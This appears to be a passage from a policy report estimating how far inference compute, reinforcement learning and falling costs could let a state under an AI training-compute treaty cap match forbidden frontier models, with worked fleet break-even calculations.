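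He measured the rate at a score of 70%, just above the 65% that experts with doctorates achieve. Frontier models passed that level some time ago. The best model in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now scores 96.3%, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the test from its main index in September because the leading models had saturated it. A state trying to match a forbidden model would want the rate near the top of the scale, where the smaller models' curves may have flattened before reaching the target.

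### The gpt-oss pair

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Among released models, they come closest to a controlled experiment because they share a release date, similar post-training and the same three reasoning-effort settings. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the smaller model and 4.9 × 10^24 for the larger, about nine times as much. The cap in MIRI's draft treaty falls between these figures, so a state could, with approval, train a new model like the smaller one but not the larger.

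Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 3.6 billion active parameters out of 20.9 billion for the smaller model and 5.1 billion out of 116.8 billion for the larger. The larger model therefore uses only about 1.4 times as much compute per token. This removes most of the advantage in sampling compute that a smaller model has in the scaling laws.

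The model card also lists scores at each effort setting, and the table shows some of them. The scores on the first three tests are from runs without tools such as web search. MMLU is a broad set of exam questions, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of faults in real software.

| Test | 20b, low effort | 20b, high effort | 120b, low effort | 120b, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 92.5 |
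| GPQA Diamond | 56.8 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 80.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.2 | 10.9 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.4 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 62.4 |
| MMLU | 80.4 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 90.0 |
| HealthBench | 40.4 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 57.6 |

On the first four tests, the smaller model at high effort beat the larger one at low effort, so longer reasoning more than made up for a ninefold difference in training compute. On MMLU, the smaller model fell just short. On HealthBench, high effort added only 2.1 of the 12.6 points it needed to catch up. AISI also found that larger budgets hardly helped on this test. OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weakness on knowledge-heavy questions to its size. When both models run at high effort, the larger one leads on all six tests, although by less than a point on AIME.

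Ruiloba Portilla used Artificial Analysis' data on the same pair to compare how quickly each model improves as it writes more. For each test, he measured the slope of the line from low to high effort. On SciCode, where models write Python code for scientific problems, the larger model's slope was 5.15 times the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer-service cases, the smaller model's slope was steeper. These slopes are gains per tenfold increase in tokens, because he calculated them on a logarithmic scale, although he describes them as gains "per additional inference token".

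A difference in slope greatly affects how many more tokens a smaller model needs to match a larger one. If the smaller model is g points behind and gains s points for each tenfold increase in tokens, it needs 10^(g/s) times as many tokens to catch up. With a gap of 5 points and a larger model that gains 10 points per tenfold increase, the smaller model needs about three times as many tokens if it gains as quickly, and about 380 times as many if its slope is 5.15 times lower.

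Ruiloba Portilla ranked the tests by difficulty and found that the larger model tended to have the steeper slope on the harder ones. This implies that inference is least effective as a substitute for training on hard tasks. His policy section nevertheless states that inference replaces training "most effectively on harder, longer-horizon tasks", because larger models gain more there while smaller ones struggle. That reason is sound, but it supports the opposite conclusion, so policymakers should rely on his data here rather than that sentence.

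The claim about longer tasks is weaker than the one about harder tasks. The smaller model had the better slope on tau2-bench, where a case can run to 100 steps in Artificial Analysis' set-up, while SciCode is scored on single sub-problems. Each slope is calculated from two points, with no estimate of error, and a ratio of slopes can become very large because one model barely improved. In OpenAI's tests on an earlier version of tau2-bench, going from low to high effort on retail cases added 19.8 points for the smaller model and 18.4 for the larger, which agrees in direction with the tau2-bench result. On airline cases, the larger model gained slightly more, 6.6 points against 6.0.

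### What else differs between the models

Apart from the gpt-oss pair, the models in each training-compute band come from different companies and years. Ruiloba Portilla's charts by release date show newer models scoring higher with the same number of tokens. If the high-compute bands contain more recent models, the curves overstate the effect of training compute, because some of the gains came from better data and methods. The curves could also understate it, because the best small models are often recent and may have been trained on larger models' answers. Separating these effects would require sorting the models by both release date and training compute, and he had too few runs for that.

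The training compute figures for most closed models are estimates. If one estimate is off by a factor of two, a gap of 1 order of magnitude becomes 0.7 or 1.3, and the exchange rate shifts accordingly.

Averaging the ten highest scores in each cell makes common combinations of training compute and token use look better than rare ones, because it selects the best ten runs from a cell with 60 but includes every run in a cell with ten. The same model at two effort settings also counts as two runs.

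These problems weaken his finding that performance levels off. Unlike AISI's tests, his data don't come from giving one model increasingly large token budgets. Output length varied by model, and the longest runs on a curve may come from weaker models that produce needlessly long answers. His data are good evidence that models with more training score higher with the same number of tokens, but poor evidence that a given model's score stops rising as it uses more tokens.

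Artificial Analysis also scores a model's first answer, so the data leave out repeated sampling. On tasks with a reliable checker, a state could keep sampling answers after longer reasoning stopped helping. Ruiloba Portilla lists this as future work.

He also found no consistent trend in the slopes over time, but on AIME and Humanity's Last Exam the best-scoring models used more tokens in each successive half-year. Developers had been training models to reason for longer, and a limit on post-training would restrict that training.

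### How much comes from reinforcement learning

Reasoning models learn to produce long chains of thought through reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of post-training that rewards high-scoring attempts. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the direct effect of RL on performance from the effect of longer reasoning.

He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed to be its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a trend line. The gap between the older model's score and that line at the same number of tokens is the direct effect of RL, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more tokens.

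| Test | Direct effect of RL | Effect of longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ho and Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed the gains about equally to RL and to thinking. They took the reasoning model's performance with thinking switched off as the effect of RL alone, but in that mode it still wrote about twice as much as the older model. Ord's method corrects for this extra output, but it covers only one pair of models and would count any other improvement in Sonnet 3.7 as an effect of RL.

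The older model could not have gained 28 points on MATH by writing 30 times as much, because its successor learned to use the extra length through RL. A state whose models already reason well keeps both parts of the gain, but one with only pretrained base models needs some RL before it can get either.

These figures also allow a rough check on the exchange rate between inference and training compute. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that reasoning raises performance on three mathematics and science tests as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. On two of those tests, the reasoning model in Ord's comparison wrote roughly 10 to 30 times as many tokens. The exchange rate is therefore roughly 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, though the gain includes the direct benefit of RL.

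### How RL compares with inference

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated how much more RL compute it takes to match a given increase in inference compute. He used two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1, which plot AIME scores against RL compute and inference compute, each over a hundredfold increase. More inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, and more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Since the slope for RL is about half the slope for inference, he concluded that matching 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more RL compute.

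The rounded scores give a somewhat lower figure of about 4,300 times more RL for a gain of 60 points, at 33 points per hundredfold increase. A later OpenAI chart, on which scores rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, gives about 7,400 times. Ord's estimate is right to within the error in reading a chart by eye.

He found the same pattern between generations. The model o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. Similarly, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, though OpenAI has not published the figure.

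Ord also estimated that a million times more RL would match a hundredfold increase in pretraining. His estimate assumes that 1,000 times more inference would do the same, a figure he attributes to Jones and Epoch AI. Jones's result for Hex implies about 225 times more inference, which would lower Ord's RL estimate to about 50,000 times.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how much these slopes show. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and the charts have few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. Epoch AI cites the training recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which had more than twice the slope of a common earlier method, although with much less compute than o1 or o3. Epoch AI also argues that the cost of any given capability falls quickly, which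 is more relevant to the price of inference than to the slopes.

Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the share of problems a model solves, R, after RL compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, M the compute at which the model has made half its gain, and B the steepness. Most changes to the recipe affected the steepness, but a few raised the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run predicted the rest well.

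The results of RL also depend on the pretrained model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the larger of the two models in these experiments matched the smaller one's performance using a sixth as much RL compute, and then surpassed it.

### What a limit on post-training would cost

The MIRI draft limits further training of an older model to 10^23 FLOP. Khatri and colleagues put the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. If pretraining took most of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP estimated for DeepSeek-R1, the RL took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, somewhat over the limit. A state that starts with a large base model could therefore do a useful amount of RL within the limit, but perhaps not quite enough to repeat the R1-Zero run.

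On Ord's estimate, a state with good reasoning models loses little by forgoing further RL training. To make up for a tenfold increase in RL, it would need about three times as many tokens per task, and for a hundredfold increase, ten times as many. If RL is twice as effective as he thinks, as Epoch AI's example suggests it could be, those multipliers become 10 and 100, and using 100 times as many tokens would strain any inference fleet.

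Epoch AI agrees with Ord that more inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve that way. But RL also lets models solve some tasks that they couldn't have solved before with any amount of inference. For a state, this matters more than the slope, because no multiplier applies to those tasks. AISI's finding that newer models gained mainly in reach is consistent with this, although AISI could not separate the effects of RL from those of pretraining.

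Because returns to RL flatten, the limit would restrict a model least if it was already close to its performance ceiling when the agreement began. The performance of other models would depend heavily on the RL recipe, and a state might be unable to use a better recipe if inspectors had not approved it.

Ord doubts that RL can keep driving progress as it did in 2025. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he expects developers to return partly to pretraining and combine it with RL and inference. If he is right, the forbidden models' lead would come partly from larger pretraining runs, and replacing a tenfold increase in pretraining compute takes far more inference than replacing a tenfold increase in RL compute.

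## Records of what a task costs

Whether a state can afford to use 10 or 100 times as many tokens on a task depends on what the task already costs. Most records are in dollars because companies publish prices much more often than compute figures. Prices include the seller's profit, so they are only a rough guide to what a state would spend running models on its own chips.

### From tokens to solved tasks

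Companies charge for each token a model reads or writes. Multiplying the price per token by the number of tokens gives the cost of one attempt. Some attempts fail, so a solved task costs more:

cost per solved task = (price per token × tokens per attempt) / success rate

The formula assumes that the user keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, can recognise success, and has the same chance each time.

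Suppose model A costs $1 per million tokens, uses 5 million tokens per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time. Each attempt costs $5, so each solved task costs $50 on average. Model B costs $10 per million tokens, uses 1 million tokens per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time. Each attempt costs $10, so each solved task costs $20 on average. Model A costs two and a half times as much per solved task even though its tokens cost a tenth as much.

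Checking widens the gap in cost per solved task, because someone has to check the failed attempts too. If an engineer paid $120 an hour takes half an hour to check each attempt, a solved task costs $650 with model A and $140 with model B. An average success rate can also be misleading, because retrying tasks the model never solves only wastes money.

Even the price per token varies. An AI agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and the provider charges less for this because it has stored ("cached") the intermediate calculations. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of programming agents, cached text made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the bill when Kimi K3 worked at low effort. The model's output made up less than 4% of the tokens but 54% of the bill, so an output token cost about 50 times as much as a cached one. We therefore can't work out what a 50-million-token attempt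 costs without knowing how much of it was rereading.

### What recorded runs cost

AISI's cyber attempts, each limited to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Its partner Irregular instead limited attempts to 1,000 steps, which cost under $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on most hard ones, though a few came close to $100. These are small sums for a government, but they are costs per attempt. If 30% of attempts succeed and each attempt costs $10, each success costs about $33.

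AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger budget allows 25 times the tokens for six times the successes, so each success could take about four times as many tokens. A state should use the larger budget only for tasks that shorter attempts don't solve.

Costs at the frontier have been much higher. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a cost of about $3,000 per task for OpenAI's high-effort run of its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024.

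However, the cost of reaching a given score has often fallen quickly. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI tracked it in a 2026 report, *The Plunging Price of Thought*. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they found that answering a GPQA Diamond question at an overall accuracy of 81% cost $0.30 in early 2025 and, less than 18 months later, $0.0004 with OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna. Pplware calls the early 2025 model o3 but gives the launch date of the smaller o3-mini.

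Epoch AI gives another example from FrontierMath, and its older price series gives one for MMLU.

| Test and score | Earlier record | Later record | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 81% | $0.30 per question, early 2025 | $0.0004 per question, mid-2026 | 725 times |
| FrontierMath, about 27% | 43 million output tokens, o4-mini at high effort, April 2025 | 5 million output tokens, GPT-5.2 at low effort, December 2025 | About 3 times |
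| MMLU, at least 87% | $15 per million tokens, GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | $0.18 per million tokens, Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | 83 times (per token) |

The FrontierMath example shows why we need to track tokens and cost separately. GPT-5.2 used about a ninth of the tokens, but each token cost about three times as much, so the total cost fell only threefold.

Costs also vary widely between models on the same day. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that work with data, used list prices from 6 October 2026. A run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task, and one with the open-weight model GLM cost $0.055. Even if Astra solved every task, GLM would cost less per solved task as long as it solved more than about one in 150 and checking which ones it had solved was cheap. A state with open-weight models could therefore afford many attempts at each task. Dividing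 the work among several agents multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models.

### Why estimates of the decline differ

Published estimates of how fast costs fall range from a factor of less than 2 a year to more than 70. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from 21,024 posted prices and found that the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running Artificial Analysis' main set of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year. The table gives these and other estimates as annual factors.

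| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Price per token at constant capability, across models on sale | 1.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test at a given score | 5 to 10 times |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Cost of reaching a given capability, rough estimate | 5 to 10 times |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score, five tests | 13 times |
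| Epoch AI's older series | Price per token at a given score | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Cost of running a set of tests at a given score | 73 times |

Part of the spread comes from token use. The older Epoch AI series tracks token prices but not the rise in tokens per answer since reasoning models appeared, so it overstates how much the cost of a task has fallen. Epoch AI now regards it as poor evidence for that reason.

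The age of a capability matters even more. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that, in Emberson and Roodman's data, costs fell 66% a quarter just after a model first reached a score and 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, those rates would cut costs by factors of about 75 and 5. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar contrast on GPQA Diamond, where costs fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores and 1.7 for the lowest. If a cap stopped new capability levels from appearing, existing levels would all age, and we should expect the average cost decline to slow for that reason alone.

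Ruiloba Portilla's figure of 73 times a year is the least stable of these. He fitted a trend line at each of several score levels and took the median rate. When he gave more weight to the lines that fitted best, the rate became 32,000 times a year because one line began with o1, which was very expensive to run, but without that line it was 27 times a year.

Zhu's estimate is low partly because it averages over the whole market, whereas the others mostly follow the cheapest model at each score. But even when he followed the cheapest model above a fixed capability level, the price fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year for models above the January 2025 median and 2.3 for those in the top quarter. The period also matters, because his index fell in 2025 but not between January and July 2026.

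Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task, which is closer to what a state needs to know, but he could not establish that it had fallen. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and applied it to earlier months. All of his estimated ranges include zero, and he withdrew an earlier claim about this price in the latest version of the paper. His result doesn't refute Emberson and Roodman, because his series includes only 14 of the 87 models that set their lowest costs.

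All of these estimates rely on test scores, and developers may train models specifically for well-known tests. Costs for ordinary work may therefore have fallen less.

The best available performance has meanwhile become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on each of three tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Reaching a fixed score gets cheaper, but each new record takes a larger model or longer reasoning. The estimate is based on only five to seven record-holders per test. When the researchers held cost constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast, but scores on AIME and SWE-bench Verified slowed much less.

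The falling costs apply to a state that only wants to match the best model that existed when the cap began. If the state instead tries to match the models that developers would have trained later, its costs could rise even as each fixed level of capability gets cheaper.

### Are AI agents getting more expensive relative to people?

A rising cost per task may only mean that models now do larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. To account for this, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* divides the cost of an attempt by the time a human engineer would need for the same task. His figures come from a METR chart that shows how long a task each model can complete with a 50% success rate as spending rises. The chart also shows the cost of human engineers, at $120 an hour.

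On the chart, each model's cost per hour of human work is lowest at a certain task length and rises for longer tasks. The last column shows Ord's hourly figures divided by $120.

| Model | Task | Cost per hour of human work | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | At its cheapest point | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | Where performance starts to level off | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | About 45 minutes of human work | $13 | 11% |
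| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | 100% |
| o3 | At its cheapest point | $40 | 33% |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | 292% |

Attempts at the longest tasks succeed only half the time. An o3 attempt at a 1.5-hour task costs $525, so a solved task costs $1,050 on average, compared with $180 for the engineer.

Ord found that models able to do longer tasks tended to have higher hourly costs. He concluded that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that part of METR's reported progress depends on unsustainable spending. He called the evidence moderate.

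Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagrees. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for measuring cost as a share of what a person would charge for the same task. If a newer model does a task twice as long for twice the money, that share hasn't changed, and progress of this kind can continue without AI becoming uneconomic. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The charts in the piece illustrate the argument with invented data, so they cannot show that the share stayed constant.

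Dividing Ord's hourly cost by $120 gives the share of human cost, so the two measures differ only in their units. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the data show.

Ord's data do not show that the share rose over time, because he plotted hourly costs against task length rather than release date. OpenAI released GPT-5 four months after o3, and at the top of its range GPT-5 handled longer tasks than o3 at about a third of the hourly cost. Grok 4's lowest hourly cost was about the same as that of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from the previous year. Both comparisons favour Redwood Research. Ord also warned that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, so the true costs might be several times lower.

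Gundlach and colleagues' results favour Ord. The questions in GPQA Diamond do not get longer from year to year, so the cost of having a person answer them stays about the same. If the cost of running the record-holding model on them at least triples each year, it must be rising as a share of the human cost, though that share may still be very small.

The data for single models support Ord's view. GPT-5's attempts cost about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a 2-hour one, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. The increase was smaller in AISI's cyber results, where a budget 20 times larger extended the time horizon only six or seven times, so the tokens allowed per hour of human work roughly tripled. Redwood Research also expects returns to worsen once a model nears its limit, and suggests that in some areas doubling the length of a task might take eight times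 the compute.

A state under a training cap would face these rising costs even if Redwood Research is right about the industry. New models keep costs down by extending the range of tasks that AI can do cheaply. A state limited to old models would mostly have to handle longer tasks by spending more on running the model it has. It might still pay more than the human wage if it has too few experts or needs an answer quickly.

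### Which declines would survive a cap

Most of the records above compare an older model with a newer one. A cap would stop some new models but not every source of lower costs, so a planner needs to know how much each source contributed.

Gundlach and colleagues give the most useful breakdown of falling prices, separating the effects of hardware, algorithms and competition. They assumed that open-weight models sell at close to cost, because anyone can run them, and found that prices for the best-value ones fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on both GPQA Diamond and AIME. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves about 3.2 for better algorithms. When they included all models, prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on AIME, and they attributed the extra decline to competition.

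The uncertainty is large. The 90% confidence interval for algorithmic progress on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8 times a year. When Gundlach and colleagues used all open-weight models instead of only the best-value ones, they found no clear decline in cost on that test after adjusting for hardware.

Their split is also too coarse for a planner. "Algorithms" includes better serving software, which works on existing models and which a cap leaves alone. It also includes better training data and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones (distillation), both of which a cap restricts. Nobody has published a breakdown of the category.

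**New chips.** Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. A cap on training alone would not stop this growth, because it requires no new model. But the gains came in bursts as buyers moved to new generations of chips, and the MIRI draft would restrict research into better ones. Under that draft, new chips would keep lowering the cost of a task only until the fleet had adopted the best existing designs.

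**Serving software.** OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for the mid-sized Terra, and credited greater efficiency. Large cuts like these are rare for models that have already been released. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that one of its models had rewritten the code that runs the models' calculations on its chips, which helped cut serving costs by 20%.

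A 20% saving could cover Terra's price cut but only a small part of Luna's. The rest could come from other efficiency gains or a lower profit margin, but OpenAI has not published a breakdown. Competition may have contributed. Willison notes that the cut made Luna cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

When Zhu followed each model's own price from month to month, he found that it fell only about 7% a year. Nearly all of the price decline at constant capability came from new models that offered more for a similar price. However, the cost of running an old model can fall while its list price stays the same. Since chips improved by 49% a year, sellers probably kept some of the savings. A state with its own chips would get those savings instead.

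**Shorter reasoning.** Developers can train a model to reach the same answer in fewer tokens. Epoch AI says Anthropic did this between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. A state could do the same with an old model if it stayed within the draft's limit on further training. No estimate shows how much of the overall decline came from shorter reasoning.

**New, smaller models** would remain an option only at permitted sizes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is below the draft's cap, but even at high effort it fell well short of the 81% on GPQA Diamond that Luna reached so cheaply. OpenAI has not published Luna's training compute, so we don't know whether a state could lawfully train a similar model. Epoch AI also warns that heavily distilled models are more brittle and do especially well on benchmarks, and that models below some size probably can't be good general agents.

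Better training methods may also yield smaller gains under a cap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that training became 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In that estimate, changes that depend on scale account for a factor of 2,700, and changes that help at any scale account for the remaining factor of 2.6. A developer who cannot scale up would miss any further gains from scale-dependent changes. The paper notes that other measures of efficiency progress imply a figure much higher than 2.6.

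When competition lowers prices by cutting profit margins, the cost of running a model stays the same, so a state that runs its own chips would not benefit.

We can roughly bound the progress that would remain. If chips kept improving at the present rate but nothing else did, the same money would buy about 3.3 times as much inference after three years. If all the algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured also continued, it would buy about 110 times as much, or two orders of magnitude. Emberson and Roodman's rate, which includes the effect of new models of every size, would cut costs by a factor of about 2,200 over the same period.

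At an exchange rate of 1, even the upper bound of 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) is less than the 3.5 OOM of progress that would be lost over three years under a cap. Ord expected costs to fall a thousandfold within about five years, but with better chips alone that would take about 17 years.

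## What a national serving fleet could deliver

If a state's model can match the forbidden one by using k times as much compute on each task, the benefit to the state depends on how many chips it has, how many tasks it needs done and how long it can wait for the answers.

### Break-even volume

In the notation used earlier, the forbidden model takes T₁ FLOP to train and the state's model took T₀. The forbidden model would use c FLOP on a task, and the state's model uses k × c. By keeping the smaller model, the state saves T₁ − T₀ once and pays an extra (k − 1) × c on every task. The saving runs out at the break-even volume:

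break-even volume = (T₁ − T₀) / ((k − 1) × c)

Below this number of tasks, the smaller model takes less total compute than training and running the larger one would have. Above it, a state that obeys the cap uses more compute and also gives up capability.

Amer and colleagues published a bound of this kind for their early checkpoints. Both of their models have the same number of parameters. The early one has a fraction r of the full training compute and uses λ times the inference, and the finished one trained on N_train tokens. They calculate that the early checkpoint saves compute as long as

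N_infer ≤ 6(1 − r)/(λ − 1) × N_train

The 6 comes from their assumption that a training token takes six times as much compute as an inference token. The usual counts are 6N FLOP for a training token and 2N for an inference token, which gives a ratio of 3, so the bound should be half as large. In one of their examples, with 3 trillion training tokens, r = 0.4 and λ = 8, the bound is 1.54 trillion inference tokens, or 1.5 billion answers of 1,024 tokens each. With a ratio of 3, it falls to about 750 million answers.

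The paper's text also defines N_infer as all the tokens generated, including the extra samples. But the derivation multiplies N_infer by λ, so N_infer must be the number of tokens the finished model would have generated, and the early checkpoint generates λ times as many.

They get their headline figure of 70 billion answers by assuming that 20% more inference makes up for 80% less training. None of their experiments shows a trade that good. TinyLlama needed eight samples to make up for 92.4% less training. With those values and a ratio of 3, the limit is about 1.2 billion answers.

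Amer and colleagues count inference only until the company next retrains its model. A state under a cap may keep the same model for years, so any heavily used model will eventually pass break-even. In an example from Villalobos and Atkinson, if 300 million people each used 1,000 tokens a day, a model the size of GPT-3 would process 110 trillion tokens in a year, using about ten times the compute it took to train. At that volume, if inference compute were doubled, the extra compute would equal the training run's in five weeks.

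### A worked example

Take a state that holds a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for new models, and wants to match one trained with 10^25. The example rests on these assumptions:

- Both models follow the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives them about 91 billion and 289 billion parameters.
- Each token costs 2N FLOP. This leaves out the text the model reads and the additional cost of attending to long texts.
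- The larger model writes 10,000 tokens per task. The smaller one needs 14.4 times as many, the factor calculated earlier from released models' results on GPQA Diamond.
- With those tokens, the smaller model succeeds as often as the larger one, and checking answers costs nothing.
- The fleet has 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and achieves 30% of that peak around the clock. It therefore performs 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

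| | Smaller model | Larger, forbidden model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Tokens per task | 144,000 | 10,000 |
| Compute per task | 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP | 5.8 × 10^15 FLOP |
| Tasks the fleet can do in a day | 99 million | 449 million |
| Time to train on the whole fleet | 9 hours | 3.9 days |

The smaller model writes 14.4 times as many tokens, but each takes less than a third as much compute, so it uses about 4.6 times as much inference compute per task (k ≈ 4.6). Training it takes 9 × 10^24 fewer FLOP, but each task takes about 2 × 10^16 more. The extra inference therefore cancels the training saving after about 440 million tasks, which the fleet completes in four and a half days.

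The state can match the forbidden model on each task, but it completes 78% fewer tasks. To return to 449 million tasks a day, it would need about 455,000 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000. Epoch AI's growth model expresses this loss by making total output proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute and c is the exchange rate. If c = 1, the same fleet with a tenth of the training compute would produce a tenth of the output. The worked example implies a smaller loss, with a c of about 0.66.

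The example also shows how tempting it would be to cheat. The state could complete the forbidden run in under four days if the links between its chips were fast enough for training. It would give up about 380 million tasks during the run, then gain 350 million a day, so it would make up the loss little more than a day after the run finished. Any fleet large enough to replace the forbidden model in everyday use can also train that model quickly, which is why the draft requires continuous verification at serving sites.

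### Imitating a model trained with 10^27 FLOP

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule for tasks whose answers are easy to check requires more inference for the same reduction in training. The calculation below uses the high end of that rule's range, a million times the inference compute for a thousandth of the training compute.

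The rule doesn't specify which model's inference compute to multiply by a million. The earlier AlphaCode example starts from the bigger model's compute, so the million here multiplies the forbidden model's compute per task.

A Chinchilla-style model trained with 10^27 FLOP has about 2.9 trillion parameters, and generating 10,000 tokens with it takes 5.8 × 10^16 FLOP. A task that uses a million times as much compute would take 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP and occupy all 100,000 chips for 32 minutes. The fleet could do 45 such tasks a day and would reach break-even after about 17,000 tasks, which would take more than a year. Applying the million-fold multiplier to the smaller model's ordinary compute instead would make the fleet seem 32 times more capable than it is, with each task taking one minute and break-even coming at about 550,000 tasks.

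With this budget, the 91-billion-parameter model can make about 32 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. The test that judges them must be extremely strict, because even a test that wrongly accepts one answer in a million would let through about 30 wrong ones.

If an H100 costs $2 an hour, one of these tasks costs around $107,000, compared with about $1.9 billion for the forbidden pretraining run. A government could easily justify spending $107,000 on an important enough problem.

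### Which results are fragile

The factor of 14.4 could be anywhere from about 6 to 200 because the bands of training compute behind it are wide. The table repeats the worked example for that range and for 25, the factor implied by the originally reported 1.4 orders of magnitude.

| Extra tokens for the smaller model | k | Tasks a day | Break-even volume | Time to break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
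| 6.3 times | 2.0 | 225 million | 1.6 billion | 7.0 days |
| 14.4 times | 4.6 | 99 million | 440 million | 4.5 days |
| 25 times | 7.9 | 57 million | 230 million | 4.0 days |
| 200 times | 63 | 7 million | 25 million | 3.5 days |

Break-even volume varies by a factor of more than 60, but the time to reach it only doubles. The fleet takes 3.5 days to perform as much computation as the state saved on training, and the time to break-even is 3.5 days multiplied by k/(k − 1), regardless of the number of tokens per task. Unless k is close to 1, a planner can therefore estimate how soon a fully used fleet will pass break-even from only the size of the fleet and the size of the forbidden run.

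If the smaller model needs less than about 3.2 times as many tokens as the larger one, k falls below 1 and there is no break-even, because the smaller model uses less compute at any volume. That could happen on tasks where both models use most of their compute to read long documents.

Uncertainty about the exchange rate matters far more when the gap is wide, because each additional OOM of training multiplies the error again. Over a gap of three OOM, a rate of 1 requires a thousand times the inference, and the fleet finishes a task in two seconds. At a rate of 1.5, a task takes one minute, and at a rate of 2, it takes the 32 minutes calculated above. As the rate rises from 1 to 2, break-even falls from 17 million tasks to 17,000. Epoch AI warns that the trade usually works over only a few OOM, so the two-second figure may be impossible for any fleet to achieve.

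The fleet's output also depends on model design, since mixture-of-experts models take much less compute to run than Chinchilla-style ones. If OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b needed 144,000 tokens to match what gpt-oss-120b does with 10,000, the fleet could do about 2.5 billion tasks a day with the smaller model and 25 billion with the larger. Both numbers are far higher than in the worked example, but the state would now lose 90% of its output by using the smaller model, because the two models use nearly the same compute per token.

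### Chips in China, the United Arab Emirates and France

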